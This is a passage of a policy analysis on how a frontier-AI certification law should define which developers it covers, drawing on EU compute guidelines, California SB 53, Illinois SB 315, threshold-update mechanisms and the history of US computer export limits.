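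The EU count includes synthetic text that the developer rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. But publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to data a developer generated itself. The developer in the example could publish its synthetic data and perhaps reduce its total to 8.5 × 10^24. A certification law should count data that the developer or an affiliate generated, whether or not anyone published it.

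The guidelines leave out computation whose only benefit is what people learn from it, which would seem to include most failed runs. This is reasonable for measuring one model, as long as failed runs count when the developer reuses their parameters. But a failed run can still be dangerous while it lasts. SB 53 handles this well by covering anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computation. A developer that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it after 10^25 is still a frontier developer.

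A model can also cross the threshold long after its release. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training begins as work on the same model. If a model starts at 8 × 10^24 operations and each monthly update adds 3 × 10^23, it passes 10^25 with the seventh update. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to keep monitoring the total.

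### When one company modifies another's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a second firm trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25. That is less than a third of the original figure, which would be 2 × 10^25, so the second firm doesn't become a provider. Yet if it had used the same amount of computation to train a model from scratch, the EU would have presumed that the model posed systemic risk.

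If the original developer keeps its figure secret and the second firm cannot estimate it, the limit under the guidelines is instead a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The same modification is then four and a half times the limit, and the firm becomes a provider with its own duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The firm would therefore benefit from finding a high estimate of the original model's compute.

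The Commission chose a relative limit, a third of the original model's compute, because the same training data takes more computation to process in a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed limit instead, which the California State Assembly gives as 3 × 10^25 operations. The two limits are nearly the same for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the EU limit is about eleven times as high. A certification law could use either a third of the original compute or its own threshold, whichever is lower. It should also add together successive modifications by the same company, so that a firm can't avoid the limit by splitting one large change into several small ones.

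The one-third threshold is more an administrative judgement than a scientific boundary. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They proposed that the US count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Their finding suggests that modifications well below a third can matter, though a 2% improvement is small.

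SB 53 may leave a gap when two companies each do a large share of the work. If one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, which is over the threshold for a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross that threshold, and arguably neither company meets that condition. The EU test would make the second company a provider, because its modification used 75% as much computation as the original training. A simple fix is to put the duty on whichever company takes the model over the threshold.

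If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online service, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the parameters. This will often be the developer, which can also monitor the training and refuse it. A compute test won't identify a company that removes a model's safeguards using little compute, so the law needs a separate clause. It could require anyone who deliberately weakens a covered model's safeguards to notify the regulator first, regardless of how much compute they use.

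### Models that learn from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

Suppose the teacher took 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the teacher uses 2 × 10^24 operations to generate 5 trillion tokens. If training the student takes another 3 × 10^24, the student's EU total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold.

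Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. Multiplying the student's own 3 × 10^24 operations by ten would put it well above 10^25. But ten is the top of their range, and they acknowledge that the experiments behind it weren't designed to measure such savings. Counting all of the teacher's compute would be even cruder, because a small company that trained on a few thousand chatbot answers could have 10^26 operations added to its total.

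Certifying the developer solves part of this problem, because a company that distils its own large model is already in scope for having trained the teacher. The difficult case is a student that learns from another company's model. In that case, the law could require a developer that deliberately trains on a large volume of a covered model's outputs to notify the regulator and test the student for dangerous abilities. Whether the developer needs a certificate would then depend on the test results rather than an adjusted compute figure.

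### Counting money

SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls and anyone under the same control. Control can be indirect, so owning a developer through a chain of holding companies doesn't exclude the owner's revenue. But the definition doesn't say how large a shareholding amounts to control. If two rich companies each own half of a new laboratory, each could argue that it can't control the laboratory alone, so its revenue doesn't count. A drafter could address this by treating any owner with at least a quarter of the votes, or a veto over the budget, as an affiliate.

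The engrossed version of Illinois SB 315 deals with joint ventures more directly. Its definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any group "acting in concert", so a regulator could treat partners who train a model together as one developer. The bill also requires each privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, which would help the regulator find hidden affiliates. According to the National Law Review, the penalty for not filing the statement with this list is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company earning more than $500 million.

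The law should also say whether sales between affiliates count. Suppose a parent earns $400 million from customers and its subsidiary earns $150 million by renting computers to the parent. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $550 million, but the group earned only $400 million from outsiders. Consolidated accounts already leave out internal sales, so the law could use consolidated revenue.

Neither California nor Illinois counts only the revenue a developer earns within the state, so the natural reading is that worldwide revenue counts. This makes sense for certification, because a model sold mainly in Asia can cause just as much harm in Chicago. Counting only local revenue would also give companies a reason to book sales through a foreign subsidiary.

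Both states use revenue from the preceding calendar year, which leaves unclear when a takeover makes a developer "large." If a company that had $5 billion of revenue last year buys a small frontier developer in March, the developer might become "large" immediately because its new affiliate's revenue counts. If a court counts only the affiliates the developer had last year, it might not become "large" until January. The first reading is better for safety, since the buyer can pay for certification immediately, but the law should state it explicitly.

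For a test based on spending, SB 1047's pricing rule is worth reviving. The bill valued computing at the average market price of cloud services when training began. If an investor charged a developer 50 cents an hour for chips that normally rent for $2, 50 million chip-hours would count as $100 million, even though the developer paid $25 million.

### Joining and leaving the scheme

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois gives a new large frontier developer 90 days to hire an auditor. The engrossed bill sets no date for the auditor's report, and it gives the developer no similar grace period to write the safety framework that the auditor will check.

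An AI developer would probably need more than 90 days to get a certificate, though nobody knows how long it would take because no one has yet run a compulsory scheme for frontier AI. Under international shipping guidelines, a company should have run its safety management system for at least three months before it gets a full certificate, so that auditors have records to examine. If an AI developer had to do the same, and also needed three months to find a certifier, two for the audit and three to correct faults, the total would be about 11 months, or less if some steps overlapped.

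Without an interim certificate, the law would have to stop a new entrant from training for most of a year or let it train unchecked. An interim certificate lasting up to 12 months, as in shipping, avoids both. The developer should still need some safeguards on the first day, such as secure storage for the model's parameters, an isolated place for tests, a way to report incidents and a named person who can stop a run. The certifier could check these in weeks. The interim certificate could also limit the size of training runs until the full audit. It should be renewable only if the certifier causes a delay, and a company that takes over an existing developer's staff and models shouldn't get a fresh 12 months.

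The law also needs a rule for developers that dispute whether it covers them. In the EU, a provider that argues its model poses no systemic risk must meet its duties while the Commission decides. A certification law could likewise require compliance during a dispute, and provide an interim certificate so that the developer can keep working.

Neither state law has an express exit clause. A developer that earned $520 million in 2028 and $480 million in 2029 would lose the heavier duties in January 2030, even if it were running the same models and training a larger one. If its revenue recovered, it would come back into scope a year later. Separate entry and exit thresholds would prevent this. For example, a developer might enter at $500 million and leave only after two consecutive years below $400 million.

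The two states' definitions also differ in tense. California covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so coverage could be permanent, while the Illinois bill covers anyone who "trains" one. A company that stopped training in 2028 but still runs its old models could therefore have a better argument in Illinois that it is no longer covered.

Certification should depend less on a fall in a developer's revenue than on the models it still holds. A bankrupt developer may have dangerous models and no money to guard them. It should remain in the scheme until it has deleted its covered models, transferred them to a certified company, or shown the regulator that they no longer need special care. Deleting the developer's own copy of an open-weight model achieves little, so the developer's remaining duties for that model would mostly be to report newly discovered dangers.

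### Exemptions

The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some duties to document their models, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission doesn't count a model as open source if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The exemption exists because open publication already gives people much of the information. This reason doesn't apply to certification, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't show how the developer tested it, and the developer can't recall the parameters if the tests were poor. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and a certification law shouldn't have one either.

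Few university laboratories would need an academic exemption. The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example cost $144 million, so a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the same prices, which few laboratories can afford. But a large private university can have revenue above $500 million, and SB 53 has no academic exemption, so a university that trained a frontier model might have the same heavier duties as a company. That seems right if the model is equally dangerous. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. Copying this exclusion would defeat the purpose of requiring a certificate before training.

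The guidelines usually treat a research consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider in some cases. For certification, the members should have to name one organisation that can stop the training run, and that organisation should hold the certificate.

Government work is harder for a state legislature to regulate. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The Illinois bill's definition of a person includes only nongovernmental bodies, so the bill would cover a private university's laboratory but might not cover a state university's. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

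Exempting the government activity is better than exempting the company. A developer that sells one model to both the army and the public should keep its certificate, and auditors with security clearance could examine the secret parts. If a contract conflicts with an audit requirement, the government agency should have to confirm the conflict in writing. Otherwise developers could ask for contract terms that excuse them from audits.

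Foreign developers should get no exemption. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. The EU also covers foreign providers that put models on its market, and most of them must appoint a representative there. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. The regulator then has a local company to hold responsible, but that company may know very little about how the model was trained. A certification law could instead forbid the sale unless the original developer has a certificate.

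Covering foreign developers also doesn't help if they fall below the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53's threshold left out DeepSeek's then-latest models. US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Closing the gaps in a compute count

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss four activities that can make a model more capable without adding much to its official compute total: fine-tuning, reusing another model, expanding an existing model, and using extra computation when the model runs. Developers do all of these for ordinary engineering reasons, so the drafter should aim to count them properly without treating them as evidence of bad faith. Dividing the work among several companies creates another gap in the count.

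| Activity | How it can fall outside the count | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | The law counts only pre-training | Count all later training by the developer |
| Training on a teacher's outputs | The law ignores the teacher's training | Require notice and tests when the teacher is a covered model |
| Expanding a trained model | The count starts again with the larger model | Carry forward the compute of any model whose parameters the developer reuses |
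| Extra computation in use | The law counts only training | Let the regulator designate developers on test results |
| Dividing the work | Each company's share is below the threshold | Add up the work of affiliates and partners on the same model |

SB 53 and the EU guidelines already contain the first clause, and the guidelines have most of the third. But carrying compute forward doesn't account for the compute that expansion saves, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate at 20% to 76%. A model that took 6 × 10^24 operations in all might therefore match one trained from scratch with 7.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25. That range is too wide for an automatic adjustment, but it would justify asking the developer for test results.

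No list will cover every technique, so the law also needs a general anti-avoidance clause. It could let the regulator disregard an arrangement if its main purpose was to stay below a threshold and it left the danger unchanged. The clause would apply to a developer that moves the last tenth of a training run to a friendly company, but not to one that trains a smaller model, because training a smaller model reduces the activity that the law is meant to govern.

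The clause needs limits, since nearly every company considers legal costs when it plans. Before using the UK's general anti-abuse rule for taxes, the tax authority must consider whether an arrangement was a reasonable course of action and seek an independent panel's opinion. An AI regulator could consult a similar panel of engineers and lawyers. Developers should also be able to ask for a ruling before they start training.

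### Checking the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures from developers, without an independent technical way to check them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers may choose their own estimation method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 10.4 × 10^24 and still have followed the guidelines. A certification law could allow for this error by requiring developers to give notice at about 7.7 × 10^24 operations, since 30% more than that is 10^25.

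For the hardware calculation, invoices and cloud records make it easy to check how many chips the developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran. Checking what share of their top speed the chips achieved usually requires the developer's own logs, and that share can decide the result. In the earlier example of 50,000 chips running for 60 days, the total is 7.8 × 10^25 operations if the chips achieved 30% of their top speed and 1.3 × 10^26 if they achieved 50%. The law could assume 50% unless the developer produces logs that show less.

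Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but each company sees only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside billing records. Software can also look for patterns of power and network use that suggest AI training. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested the software against someone trying to fool it.

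Software that detects AI training with 95% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag 19 of the 20 training jobs, but also 49 of the other 980. A flag is therefore enough reason to ask a customer about a job, but not to accuse the customer of breaking the law.

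Electricity meters provide a rougher check. If each chip in the 60-day run needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run uses about 100 gigawatt-hours. A data centre that used only 10 gigawatt-hours in that time almost certainly didn't host the whole run, but one that used 100 might have hosted it or done other computing, such as climate simulation. Meters built into the chips would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

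None of these methods shows what the computation was for. Meter readings don't show whether a run was a failed experiment or one whose parameters the developer kept, or whether the training data came from another company's model. The certifier needs the developer's records to find out. The law should require developers to log every large job, including its purpose, the models it started from and what happened to the result. A senior manager should sign the yearly total, and the certifier should compare a sample of the logs with invoices and interview the engineers who ran the jobs.

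## Keeping the threshold up to date

Even a carefully checked count of operations becomes less informative over time. The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold that once covered one or two companies comes to cover many. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so models that would once have exceeded the threshold fall below it. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering developers it was not meant to cover while missing others that it was.

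### How quickly training runs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Over three years, the largest runs would become 64 times larger at the low end of that range and 216 times larger at the high end. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, already five times the threshold in the state laws.

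This growth may slow. Most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier models, so the leading laboratories can still grow by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks their share may become much larger within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on total chip production, and the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year.

The projected model counts that Mondaq cites match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch first projected each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release each year, and assumed that their training compute would be distributed below the largest run much as it has been since 2010. Epoch also made projections under pessimistic and optimistic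 assumptions about AI investment.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | About $1 trillion |

Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay the increase. In the median scenario, more than 100 models exceed 10^27 operations by 2030.

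Epoch didn't forecast the number of developers, which matters more than the number of models for a law that certifies companies. About 29 companies would have crossed the threshold if each had trained eight of the 235 models, and about 78 if each had trained three. Epoch also counts only publicly known, notable models, and treats a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

Outsiders don't even know the current number precisely. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 disclosed models that had probably used at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers published too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26,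 a range that includes the state threshold. A regulator reviewing the number would need confidential figures from developers.

### How quickly the compute needed is falling

Researchers disagree much more about algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that agree fairly well: Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, a guess of about four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three times a year based on the falling price of using open models. Epoch says existing estimates range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60.

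If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take this much after t years:

10^26 / r^t

At three times a year, dividing by three twice gives 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
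| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency improves about threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. It warns that progress could speed up if AI systems take over much of the research.

The highest estimates partly reflect the choice of starting point. If a developer used an unusually large amount of compute to train a model, later developers can match it with far less, and the measured improvement looks enormous. This matters for a law because later developers could also use far less compute to match a model that only just crossed the threshold because it was trained inefficiently. But the most efficient developers aren't necessarily improving sixtyfold every year.

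The usual estimates may also exaggerate how much small developers gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many improvements save a large share of compute only in large training runs. It attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes: the switch from an older design to the transformer, which most chatbots now use, and a better balance between model size and training data. These results are extrapolated from smaller experiments. If they are right, a developer working well below the threshold catches up more slowly than the table implies, and progress would slow if the largest runs stopped growing.

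*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two direct checks that a regulator could repeat. The first is to find newer models that match an older model's capability with less compute. This indicates how far the threshold would have to fall to keep covering that capability. The second is to compare models from different years that used similar amounts of compute, which indicates how much more capable the models just below a fixed threshold have become.

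### Whether to raise, lower or keep the number

Suppose the largest training run today uses 5 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it will use 1.25 × 10^28 operations in two years. To keep the threshold at a fifth of the largest run, the regulator would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27. To keep it at the same level of capability, if the compute needed to reach that level falls threefold each year, the regulator would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^25. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 225, and even with better data on the trends, the regulator can't choose between them until the law specifies the threshold's purpose.

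Experts recommend changing the threshold in opposite directions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. By contrast, *The Closing Window* says governments must lower a threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

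Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also let more startups and academics train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them. Regulators could raise the threshold if they learned that models just above it posed little risk, or if society became better at defending itself. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. They also point out that cheaper chips affect how many companies can afford a given training run, but don't make the resulting model any more dangerous.

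For a certification law aimed at catastrophic harm, keeping the threshold fixed between reviews seems the best default. Raising it in line with the largest training runs would exempt developers whose models are as dangerous as before, and lowering it by formula would rely on a rate that nobody has measured well. The regulator should lower the threshold when tests find dangerous abilities in models below it, and raise it only with good evidence that the developers this would exempt no longer need outside checks.

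Lowering the compute threshold may not be enough if the law also has a spending threshold. The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example cost $144 million. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3 times a year, as Epoch projects, and the compute needed falls threefold each year, matching that model after two years would cost about $9.5 million. A small company could spend that much and remain far below a threshold of $1 billion over three years. To cover the company, the regulator would have to designate it or lower the spending threshold too. *The Closing Window* adds that compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

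### What happened to computer export limits

The United States has already tried to keep a computing threshold current. During the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, which foreign governments could use for weapons design and code-breaking. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from each machine's technical specifications. In 1994 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

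In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system of computer export controls that sorted countries into four groups. The important limits were for the third group, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. A computer above the limit needed an individual export licence.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
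| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, and the military limit 95-fold. Ordinary products kept reaching the old limits. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as a machine that the government classed as a weapon.

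In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. It also slowed changes to that figure by letting the president raise it only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) twice criticised how the government chose the limits. The 1995 limits relied heavily on a government-commissioned Stanford University study, which looked for a speed above that of machines too common to control but below what important military work required. In 1998 the GAO concluded that the study lacked good evidence about which computers were uncontrollable and hadn't assessed how countries of concern would use them. In 2002 it found that the government hadn't properly analysed the security effects of raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

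In December 2000 the GAO also criticised the measure itself, MTOPS. Buyers could link several computers below the limit to get the power of one above it, so controlling single machines by their speed no longer worked. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision calculations and weights them by the type of processor. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which officials later raised several times. Officials had changed the MTOPS limit five times in under three years, but took more than five years after the GAO's criticism to replace the measure.

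Replacing a measure doesn't always take so long. In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange. Nvidia soon offered versions with slower data exchange. A year later, officials dropped the data-exchange limit and added one based on processing power relative to the chip's size.

The computer limits are good evidence that a fixed performance number goes out of date quickly and that an agency with the power to change it will do so, but they are weak evidence that an AI threshold should rise. The government raised the limits mostly because buyers could get similar machines elsewhere, so it no longer thought the controls would work. Slower computers had not become harmless, since American scientists had designed nuclear weapons on machines well below 2,000 MTOPS. A certification law doesn't lose its purpose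 in the same way, because checking one developer's safety management is still useful when others can train similar models.

### Who could change the number

Legislation is the slowest way to change a threshold. Congress, for example, took eight years to raise the Dodd-Frank threshold for banks. California still left threshold changes to its legislature. Legislators removed a provision of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the bill covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this removal among the changes made in response to opponents' concerns.

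California's Department of Technology instead has to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send the legislature its recommendations. It can't change the definitions itself. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators acted on it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, if efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by two-thirds since the report.

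In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to block such an act and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports this kind of quick revision but notes that it leaves open how experts would choose the new value. Heim and Koessler add that the Act mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but not better knowledge of which models are dangerous or changes in society's ability to cope.

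President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the US Secretary of Commerce to update the order's reporting thresholds regularly, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An agency acting under a statute has a firmer legal basis, though it usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its reasons in court, which can take a year or more. Export controls are largely exempt from the requirement to consult, which partly explains how officials could revise the chip rules so quickly.

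An automatic formula avoids these delays. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a developer that had used 10^26 would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and the first developer would no longer be covered, although its own models hadn't changed. The formula also depends on figures that developers usually keep secret.

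The law could publish a schedule of future thresholds instead, but the growth rate of training compute might change. A threshold that rose fivefold every year would go from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. If the largest training run grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year from 5 × 10^26, it would reach about 3.1 × 10^27, and the law would cover almost nobody except the leading developer. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold.

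A ranking could cover, for example, the ten developers that used the most training compute in the past year. This would suit a new scheme with few auditors, because the number of certificates would stay the same. But a developer couldn't work out its rank without knowing its rivals' figures, so the regulator would have to collect them and publish a list. The eleventh developer might also be nearly identical to the tenth, and it would come into scope if two of the companies above it merged.

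| Mechanism | Speed | Predictability for developers | Main opening for lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Often years | High until a bill passes | Amendments, or blocking the bill |
| EU delegated act | Months after the Commission acts | Fairly high, because of the objection period | The Commission's draft and the objection period |
| Agency rulemaking | Often a year or more; faster for export controls | Moderate | Public comments, private meetings and lawsuits |
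| Automatic formula | Immediate | High for a published schedule, low if it follows rivals | Mostly when the legislature writes the formula |
| Ranking of developers | As often as the regulator updates the list | Low near the cut-off | How to count each developer's compute |
| Scheduled review with advice only | Depends on the legislature | High | The recommendations and any bill that follows |

### Balancing speed, predictability and lobbying

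Heim and Koessler think regulators should consider whether a threshold needs updating at least every couple of months. That is a sensible pace for collecting data, but developers can't comply with a duty that changes so often. If getting a certificate takes about 11 months, as estimated earlier, a newly covered developer needs notice and an interim certificate. The regulator could review the evidence every quarter, change the threshold at most once a year and delay any reduction by 12 months. It could designate a developer that seemed dangerous in the meantime.

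Companies worry about giving an agency this power because a future regulator could extend the law to hundreds of them. The statute could reduce that worry by letting the agency move the threshold only within a set range, such as 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 operations for a starting value of 10^25, and requiring new legislation to go outside it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold lowered to keep pace would reach the bottom of that range in about 13 months, so the legislature would still have to reconsider the range fairly often.

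Lobbying is possible under every mechanism, but it is more visible under some than others. Changes to SB 53 appeared in public drafts, although the drafts didn't show who had lobbied for them. An agency, by contrast, may meet privately with companies that know far more about the technology than its staff do. The GAO's complaints about the computer limits suggest a safeguard. Before raising a threshold, the regulator should have to publish an analysis of which developers would leave the scheme and what their models can do, and an independent body should comment on it.

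The law also has to say what happens if the regulator misses a review. If the old threshold stays in force, developers just below it gain from the delay and have a reason to keep asking for more study. A better rule would require the technical staff's recommendation to be published on the deadline and to take effect six months later, unless the regulator gave written reasons for choosing a different threshold.

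## Testing a draft rule on example developers

Before a legislature adopts a scope rule, the drafter can apply it to a few example developers and record which ones it covers. The drafter should first write down which of them the rule ought to cover, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. The regulator can repeat the exercise at each review of the threshold.

### Six developers and five rules

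These six companies are invented. All money figures are annual and have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Training compute | Total revenue | AI research spending | Dangerous hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| Conglomerate | 2 × 10^25 | $100 billion | $200 million | No |
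| Open-weight developer | 8 × 10^25 | $300 million | $250 million | Yes |
| Small cyber firm | 10^24 of its own | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Retailer | None | $40 billion | None | No |

The small firm further trains the open-weight developer's model to find weaknesses in computer systems. The rules count only the small firm's own computation. The conglomerate earns $100 million of its revenue from AI, and the four specialist AI companies earn all of theirs from it. The last column assumes that the tests are accurate and that dangerous hacking ability is the only reason to certify a developer, so an ideal rule would cover the four companies marked "yes".

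| Developer | Revenue over $500 million | Compute over 10^26 and that revenue | Compute over 10^26, and that revenue or research over $1 billion | Compute over 10^25 | Dangerous ability in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funded newcomer | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conglomerate | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight developer | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
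| Small cyber firm | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Retailer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous ones covered, out of 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless ones covered | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rule based on revenue alone does worst, because it requires a certificate from a business that has never trained a model and misses three of the four dangerous companies.

Adding the compute test, as the state laws do, removes the retailer and the conglomerate but still leaves out the newcomer, even though it used twice the threshold compute. Under SB 53, the newcomer would have only the basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 15 days. According to the National Law Review, only large frontier developers have to send regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This exemption is odd for a laboratory that has few customers and probably uses its models mostly in-house.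 Both the National Law Review and Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the $1 million fines as applying to large frontier developers, so the newcomer seems to face no fine for breaching its duties.

The conglomerate test case exposes a gap in guidance. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, gives the outcomes for companies that meet both thresholds, only the compute threshold, or neither. It doesn't mention companies that meet only the revenue threshold, as the conglomerate does. The Act doesn't cover the conglomerate, but the conglomerate's lawyers would have to work that out from the definitions.

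The third rule covers the newcomer because of its research spending. It still misses the open-weight developer, which used 80% of the threshold amount of compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 fixes this but also covers the conglomerate, whose model is harmless. With $100 billion of revenue, the conglomerate can easily afford a $2 million certificate, but its audit takes up the time of specialists who could be examining a dangerous developer.

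The capability rule gets a perfect score only because the example assumes perfect tests. In practice, the rule would cover the newcomer only after it had built a dangerous model, and weak testing could miss the open-weight model. The rule also covers the small firm, which would have to spend 40% of its revenue on a $2 million certificate.

The best rule also depends on how much harm certification prevents. If it prevents $5 million of harm a year at each dangerous developer, as in the earlier invented example, the 10^25 rule yields a net gain of $7 million and the third rule $6 million. If it prevents only $3 million, the 10^25 rule yields $1 million and the third rule $2 million.

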